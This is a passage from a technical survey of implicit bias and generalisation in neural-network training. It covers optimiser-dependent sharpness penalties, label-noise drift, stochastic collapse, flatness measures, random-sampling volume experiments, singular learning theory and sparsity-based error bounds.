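Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) show in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that changing the optimiser changes the penalty. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Under label noise, that average settles at δ²Hⱼⱼ, where Hⱼⱼ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. The drift can then stop only where the sum of √Hⱼⱼ is stationary along M, whereas under SGD it can stop only where the sum of Hⱼⱼ is stationary. In a diagonal network, minimising the sum of Hⱼⱼ amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients, and minimising the sum of √Hⱼⱼ amounts to an ℓ0.5 penalty, which favours sparse solutions more strongly.

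In the weighted variant, Adam's sum is |u1| + |v1| + 2|u2| + 2|v2|. It is 2 for the solution on neuron 1 and about 2.83 for the solution on neuron 2, but rises to 3.46 between them. Both sparse solutions are therefore local minima of the sum, and which one Adam reaches can depend on where it starts. For SGD, the trace falls steadily from 4 at the solution on neuron 2 to 2 at the solution on neuron 1.

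Li, Wen and Lyu tested the prediction with 10,000 coordinates and 50 nonzero coefficients. As they added data, Adam's test loss dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 examples, while SGD's fell gradually. Adam's advantage depends on the network. When they trained products of two or five matrices to recover a low-rank matrix, Adam reached a lower value of its own sum than SGD did, but its test error was higher.

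Outside diagonal networks, a low trace need not mean few active neurons. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, study networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, output weights fixed at 1 and activations such as z³ + z. If the inputs are linearly independent, label-noise SGD with a small enough step size converges to the lowest trace on M, where every neuron outputs yᵢ/m on training example i. All m neurons are still active, but if the output weights were adjustable, they could be merged into one without changing the fit. In experiments with more examples than input coordinates, a case the theorem doesn't cover, the neurons collapsed into a few groups.

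### Step size

A large step size rules out some solutions. Gradient descent multiplies a small displacement in a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh at every step, so the displacement grows if h is above 2/η. In the weighted variant, the only positive curvature at the solution on neuron 1 is 2, so that solution is stable for η below 1. At the solution on neuron 2 the curvature is 4, so it is stable only for η below 0.5. With η = 0.6, gradient descent can settle only where the trace of the Hessian is below about 3.3. This excludes the solution with the smallest weights, but nearly all the solutions that remain are dense.

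Full-batch training often keeps the largest curvature close to 2/η, which is called the edge of stability. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* discusses this behaviour as a possible explanation of implicit bias.

Large steps can also favour sparsity through the noise. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that large step sizes bias nonlinear deep networks towards sparser solutions while the loss has levelled off. This is consistent with the formula from Pesme's group, in which a larger step size and a loss that stays high both reduce the effective starting scale. But Li, Wang and Arora cite evidence that small step sizes can have an equally good bias if training runs for longer. That fits the label-noise drift, where halving the step size quadruples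 the number of steps needed for the same movement.

### Subspaces that hold smaller networks

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes another way that noise simplifies a network. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation is zero at zero, as for ReLU or tanh, every training example gives those weights a zero gradient. SGD therefore leaves them at zero. Two neurons with identical weights also stay identical under SGD. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 subspaces where one neuron's weights are zero and 499,500 where two neurons' weights are identical, and each subspace corresponds to a smaller network.

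Noise can pull the weights into these subspaces, because it becomes weaker as they get closer. Suppose that a number is multiplied at every step by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its average stays the same, but one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.75, so almost every sequence shrinks to zero. In one dimension, with the subspace at zero, Chen and Kunin's group show that it attracts the weights if

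h + ½D″(0) > 0,

where h is the curvature of the loss there and D measures the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The curvature h may be negative, which means that the loss would fall if the neuron grew. Strong enough noise can still hold the neuron at zero, so collapse can leave the network at a saddle point with a higher training loss.

The weights can enter one of these subspaces without reaching a singular point of M, so this doesn't contradict Musat's conclusion that standard training of a smooth network will almost never meet one. At (1, 1, 0, 0), in either version of the example, neuron 2 is off and M is smooth there. If collapse happens at a saddle, the weights are not on M at all.

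Singular points matter when a much smaller network fits the data. In Li, Wang and Arora's problem, the sparse target has κ nonzero coefficients and the Jacobian J there has at most κ nonzero columns, so with κ = 50 and 500 examples its rank is at most 50 instead of 500. They therefore leave points with a zero weight out of their manifold, but they prove that the drift approaches such a point in the limit. This means that the training method that provably finds the sparse target approaches a kind of point that generic labels rule out.

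Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the pull of singular points under noise of equal strength in all directions. For one neuron with label 0, M is the cross u·v = 0. The valley around each arm widens towards the crossing, and a randomly moving point spends more time where there is more room. This creates a pull along the u axis proportional to 1/u, which grows without limit near the crossing, and the limiting process reaches the crossing and stops there. For more complicated sets, Larsson's calculation suggests that the weights move through more and more singular parts of the set. It identifies what the limiting process should be but doesn't prove that training converges to it, and it doesn't cover ReLU networks or label noise. Real SGD noise is also far from equal in all directions. Huang and Deng describe it as strongest where the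 loss is steepest, with occasional long jumps.

Label noise also pulls the weights towards the centre of the cross, but the pull is proportional to u, so it fades as they get closer. A small change in the label makes little difference. With label 0.0001, the trace on the smooth hyperbola is lowest at u = v = 0.01 and u = v = −0.01, the points closest to the origin. Musat's statement is therefore correct for exact fits to generic labels, but training can end very close to a point that would be singular for slightly different labels.

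### Larger networks

The drift theorems apply to any architecture with a smooth enough loss whose minima form a manifold, in the limit of small weight decay or small steps. Whether the drift ends at a sparse solution depends on the particular network, and the proofs of sparsity for label noise mostly concern diagonal networks.

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on small datasets with two input coordinates, using SGD and weight decay. One run used nine examples and lasted two million steps. With extra Gaussian noise in the updates, the learned function was smooth. As that noise approached zero, the function became a set of flat pieces, which a network with few distinct neurons can represent.

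Collapse has the best evidence in deep networks. Chen and Kunin's group found neurons in trained networks that had vanished or become copies of one another, which they attribute to SGD noise. No comparable result shows how far label noise or weight decay moves a large network along M, and many large networks have too few weights for M to exist. Li, Wen and Lyu's analysis of Adam leaves out weight decay, so it doesn't cover AdamW.

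## What the shape of the solution set says about generalisation

Every point of the zero-loss set M fits the training data equally well, but different points can give very different predictions on new data. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image network twice on photographs of house numbers, from the same starting weights. In the second run they added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but on test images the first got 97.1% right and the second 28.2%. For a small two-dimensional problem, they also restarted this "poisoned" training from points all along an ordinary SGD run, and found a bad solution close to each of them. So the rarity or distance of bad solutions doesn't fully explain why ordinary training does well.

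The dimension of the solution set M can't distinguish solutions that generalise from those that don't, because it is D − N at every regular point. In Musat's linear adding model, curvature and singular points can't distinguish them either. The solution set is the line w1 + w2 = 2, which contains (1, 1), which generalises, and (0, 2), which doesn't. The line has no singular points, and the curvature across it is 2 everywhere, so the valley is equally wide at both solutions.

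A linear model's Hessian is the same at every weight setting. In a neural network the weights multiply each other, so curvature and the volume of nearby low-loss weights can vary along M. For exceptional labels, M can also have singular points.

Dimension is more informative when comparing networks of different sizes. Test error often peaks near the size where networks first fit all the training data, then falls again as they grow, a pattern called double descent. Huang and Deng trace the peak in solvable models to a variance that diverges at this threshold. For a linear model with independent Gaussian inputs, label noise of variance σ² adds σ²·N/(D − N − 1) to the expected test error of the exact fit with the smallest weights. With 100 equations, that is 100σ² at 102 weights and σ² at 201. The formula applies only to the smallest-weight fit, and other points in the same solution set can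 have arbitrarily large test error.

### Flatness

The idea that flat minima generalise well goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the weights can be stored with few digits, and a network with a short description can memorise less of the noise in its training data. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), Keskar and colleagues gave the idea new support in 2017 by finding that small-batch training ends at flatter minima than large-batch training.

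The standard objection is that weights computing the same function can have very different curvatures. In the four-weight example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (10, 1/10, 0, 0) compute the same function, but the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument for ReLU networks and adds that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. If a programmer stores every weight multiplied by 1,000 and divides by 1,000 before use, all the curvatures fall by a factor of a million and no prediction changes.

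*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling the weights changes the gradient too, so the same objection would apply to gradient descent. That is a fair reason to think curvature affects where training goes. But it doesn't answer the objection to using curvature to predict test error, since two weight settings that compute the same function have the same test error even if their curvature differs. The paper also argues that weight decay should increase Hessian-based sharpness. Smaller weights give less confident scores, where the cross-entropy loss curves more. Its curvature with respect to a score z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.007 at z = 5 and 0.10 at z = 2.

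Several changes to the measure make it unaffected by rescaling. Huang and colleagues scale each group of weights to a fixed length before measuring. Another method multiplies each weight's curvature by the square of the weight and adds up the results. In the four-weight example this gives 2(β₁² + β₂²), where β₁ = u1·v1 and β₂ = u2·v2, and rescaling does not change these products. However, the sum is 2 at (1, 1, 0, 0) and 1 at (1, ½, 1, ½), although both points compute the same function. Splitting the one active neuron at the first point into 100 equal copies would lower the sum to 0.02. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) similarly notes that some measures unaffected by one kind of rescaling still change under another.

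*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* measures distance by how much the network's predictions change, which removes the dependence on coordinates. But under squared error, if the change is measured on the training inputs, this measure would rate all exact fits as equally flat. The Hessian on M is JᵀJ, which is also the matrix that defines the distance, so every steep direction has curvature 1 at every regular point.

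Flatness, measured in ways that rescaling the weights doesn't affect, has nevertheless often correlated with good generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) acknowledges this but argues that sharpness mainly reflects how complex the learned function is. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) show that the relationship depends heavily on which solutions are compared. They trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST images, then measured the basin around each solution using the loss on the smallest dataset. They defined the basin as the region, reachable in a straight line from the solution, where the loss stayed below 0.1, and estimated its volume from 500 random directions. The networks trained on 60 images had the largest basins and classified 67.5% of test images correctly, while those trained on all 60,000 had much smaller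 basins and classified 97.7% correctly.

Sharp solutions can also generalise badly. Adding wrongly labelled images, even about 3% of the dataset, shrank the basins and made the networks generalise worse. When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the optimiser or the batch size, flatter solutions did modestly better, as usual. But this correlation failed again during grokking on modular arithmetic, where basin volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose. Flatness therefore seems useful for choosing between training runs on the same data, but not as a general sign of a good solution.

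### Sampling networks at random

The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalise well take up more of weight space than those that don't, so almost any method of fitting the data would find them. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested it by drawing random weights until a network classified all the training examples correctly. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. The method is impractical for larger datasets, because a random function fits 16 examples with two classes once in 65,536 tries on average, and each further example doubles the number of tries needed.

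Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights used by Chiang's group had held SGD back. They fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD and 2,000 by random sampling, each to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the group's starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and random sampling 82.8%. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, and SGD practically stopped. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random sampling's accuracy didn't change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. Widening the networks improved SGD's accuracy but made little difference to random sampling's.

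*High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) reports a different result with more data. It estimated how much of weight space corresponds to each level of training loss and test performance, and found that the most common low-loss networks generally did better on test data than those found by SGD, especially when the networks were narrow.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) looked at the sizes in between, using networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. Their sampler moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts moves towards rare combinations more readily than moves towards common ones, so it visits both about equally often. Some runs took almost four weeks. For the smallest of their three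 architectures, the table shows the test accuracy of the typical network that fits all the training images, alongside the average for SGD.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The gap does shrink in percentage points. But on MNIST, gradient descent on the full training set did better than SGD, and its advantage over random sampling grew when measured as a ratio of errors. The typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the one from gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. These experiments also provide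 no direct evidence about M, since networks with only two possible values per weight don't form a continuous set.

There is a short argument for why random sampling should work eventually, which Pakman and colleagues credit to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues. Let p be the share of weight space, under the distribution one samples from, where the network computes the correct function. A network with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over datasets, the bad networks that fit therefore occupy at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ, while the correct ones always occupy p. The chance that a randomly sampled fit is bad is then at most

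(1 − ε)ⁿ / p.

If p is 10⁻³⁰, about 700 examples are enough to make an error rate above 10% less than 1% likely.

Functions that a small network can compute have a relatively large p. Suppose a network has ten inputs, 100 tanh neurons and one output, with no constant terms, so D = 1,100, and suppose two neurons are enough for the correct function. Those two neurons need 22 particular weights. The other 98 neurons need output weights near zero, but their 980 incoming weights can be anything, so the function fixes only 120 weights. If each of these has to be right to one part in 256, p is at least about 10⁻²⁸⁹ and the bound requires about 6,400 examples. It would require about 58,000 if all 1,100 weights mattered. The typical network that computes this function has hardly any zeros among its incoming weights, even though a two-neuron network could replace it.

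In this count, every extra neuron adds another output weight that must be near zero, so p falls as the network gets wider. This agrees with *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), which proves for matrix factorisation that randomly sampled fits generalise worse as width increases. But in the networks of Pakman and colleagues, the wider architecture did slightly better than the smallest one in nearly every case.

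### How much of weight space a trained network occupies

The literal volume around M is often infinite. With one neuron, the region where u·v lies between 0.9 and 1.1 extends forever along both axes, and its area has no limit. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, therefore ask how likely one is to draw a network from the region if one samples weights from the distribution used to start training. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the chance of drawing a network whose predictions are within 0.01 nats of the trained model's (a nat is about 1.44 bits) at

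1 in 10^360,000,000.

That is about 12 decimal digits for each of its 31 million weights. The true chance is probably higher, because their method measures how far one can move from the trained weights in random directions, while the volume depends on the few directions that allow very large moves. Without a correction, the estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by favouring directions that appear flat from the optimiser's statistics, but they don't know how close the result is to the true value.

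Comparing the volumes of different networks is more informative than looking at a single volume. Scherlis and Belrose found that poisoned training led to a smaller volume than normal training in an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, even when they measured it on images not used in the poisoning. The volume also shrank as the networks learned more during training.

All this matters for ordinary training only if SGD lands in regions roughly in proportion to their volume. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) supports this for small problems. Across between 10,000 and a million networks trained per setting, how often SGD arrived at each function correlated strongly with the probability of getting that function by random sampling. Scherlis and Belrose think exact proportionality is false for real networks, because SGD doesn't spread evenly within a basin, but they find it reasonable as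 a rule for which basin SGD lands in.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, describes volume near a solution with a single exponent. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient and m a whole number called its multiplicity. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses this definition. A smaller λ means more room around the solution.

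If the loss is x² + y², the region is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x²y², the minima form a cross. Within the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, the region where |xy| is at most √ε has area

4√ε·(1 + ½·ln(1/ε)),

so λ = ½ and m = 2. For ε equal to one in a million, the areas are about 0.000003 and 0.03. Most of this difference comes from having a line of minima instead of a point. The loss x² alone also has λ = ½, with an area of 0.004, and the crossing only adds the logarithm.

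At a smooth minimum, λ is half the number of steep directions, as Daniel Murfet explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. The learning coefficient λ is therefore N/2 at every regular point of M, so it can't rank those points any better than dimension can. Singular points can have a lower value. For example, one neuron with no activation, incoming weights a and b and output weight v, trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 0, has loss ½v²(a² + b²). M contains the line a = b = 0, where λ = 1, and the plane v = 0, where λ = ½ because the single condition v = 0 fits both labels.

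The theory uses λ to predict which solutions a Bayesian would favour. Bayesian learning weights each setting by exp(−n·L), where L is the average loss per example. Only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best in their region count for much, so a region with lowest loss L₀ gets a total weight of about exp(−n·L₀)·V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives its free energy,

F ≈ n·L₀ + λ·ln n,

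and the region with the lowest free energy wins. For example, a region with loss 0.01 and λ = 5 beats one with loss 0 and λ = 50 until there are about 49,000 examples. After that, the more accurate and more complex solution takes over.

The loss in this theory is the average over all possible data, not the training loss that defines M. For the network of 100 tanh neurons whose target needs only two, the learning coefficient λ is 60 at a typical solution, half the number of weights that the function fixes (120). It would be 550 if every weight mattered. λ therefore favours the same kind of simplicity as the volume argument, but its effect grows only like ln n.

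To estimate λ in a real network, researchers sample weights around a solution w\* with noisy gradient steps and a pull back towards w\*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does this for transformers with

λ ≈ nβ·(average loss of the samples − loss at w\*),

where β sets the strength of the noise. Each steep direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so it adds ½. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that with too much noise the samples wander into another basin, while with too little they hardly move.

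Murfet acknowledges that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification. But in a transformer with about three million weights, Murfet's group found distinct stages of training that are mostly invisible in the loss curve, as one might expect from the theory. Scherlis and Belrose found no sign of singular behaviour in their measurements, where volume scaled as if every weight mattered. They suspect this is because they measured changes in the predictions instead of the training loss, or because the starting distribution cuts off the flat directions.

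### Does a large solution set discard information?

A different argument links the dimension of M directly to simplicity. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, reasons as follows, for squared error and one output per example:

1. Each training example contributes one row to the Jacobian J, the gradient of the network's output on that example.
2. The set of weights with the same outputs can have more than D − N dimensions only if these rows are linearly dependent.
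3. Rows tend to be dependent when the network discards the difference between inputs. If several inputs produce identical activations in some layer, their rows agree for all weights after that layer, and can differ only in the earlier weights. If there are fewer earlier weights than such inputs, the rows must be dependent.
4. A solution set with more dimensions should drain a larger part of weight space, so training should favour networks that discard information.

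The first two steps are correct, and a commenter pointed out that they are a standard theorem about smooth functions. The commenter was less convinced by the link to information. If "information loss" just means that J has dependent rows, it is a new name for the phenomenon and doesn't explain it. Dependent rows also don't guarantee that M has extra dimensions. When the prediction is u² + v² and the label is 0, J is zero on M, but M is a single point.

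A further problem is that, by Cooper's theorem, J has full rank at every point of M for almost all labels. Extra dimensions require exceptional labels, such as those that a smaller network can fit. For other labels, there can at most be directions in which the loss curves very little. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, made the related point that if large weights are unlikely to begin with, the width of the directions that aren't flat can matter a great deal.

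Hebbar's own experiments didn't support step 4 either. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the dimension of the solution set poorly predicted where training ended. Adding weights made solutions with extra flat directions less common, although the learned functions became more consistent. In the replies, Hebbar said the most important thing the argument had left out was the number of separate solution sets. Hebbar later gave up the precise claim for practical networks, and thought an approximate version might hold but would be of doubtful value.

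### Do sparse solutions generalise better?

Counting gives a guarantee for sparse networks. Suppose a network has D weights, of which s are nonzero, and a computer stores each nonzero weight in b bits. There are at most (D choose s)·2^(bs) such networks, and each one with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Adding these probabilities up shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network that classifies all the training examples correctly has an error rate of at most

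[ln(D choose s) + b·s·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / n.

For the MNIST network with 795,010 weights, 60,000 images, 8 bits per weight and δ = 1%, this gives the following:

| Nonzero weights | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 97% |

Beyond that the guarantee is vacuous. Fixing the mask before seeing the data removes the first term and lowers the figure for 1,000 weights to 9%. This matches Kumar and colleagues' finding that a mask chosen using the data counts as extra parameters.

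The bound is uninformative for exact fits to generic labels. Such a fit needs at least N = kn nonzero weights, so the second term alone is at least k·b·ln 2, which exceeds 1 when k·b ≥ 2. The bound can be informative only when the labels are easier to fit than generic ones, or when the network only has to predict the correct classes, not exact values.

Experiments with pruned networks don't show that sparsity itself improves accuracy. ResNet-50 roughly keeps its accuracy at 80% sparsity but doesn't gain any, and in experiments by Evci's group, networks with the same mask differed in accuracy depending on their starting weights.

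Some dense solutions generalise as well as sparse ones, or better. The networks of Pakman and colleagues have no zero weights, yet one with 151,862 weights averaged 89% accuracy on MNIST after gradient descent on only 600 images. In Musat's adding model, the dense solution generalises and the sparse one doesn't. Sparsity helps when the target function is itself sparse in the network's coordinates, like the sparse linear targets that label-noise SGD recovers.

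When several different sparse networks fit the same data, the counting bound holds for all of them at once. Two networks that each make at most 12% errors can disagree on at most 24% of new inputs, so with enough data, sparse solutions must compute similar functions. With little data they can differ. The two-bend fits to the five points are equally sparse but disagree between the data points, and the two XOR networks disagree at (½, ½). A rule that prefers the fewest nonzero weights would choose the XOR network that outputs 0 there, but the four training examples give no reason to prefer 0 to 1. One extra label at that point would decide between the two networks.
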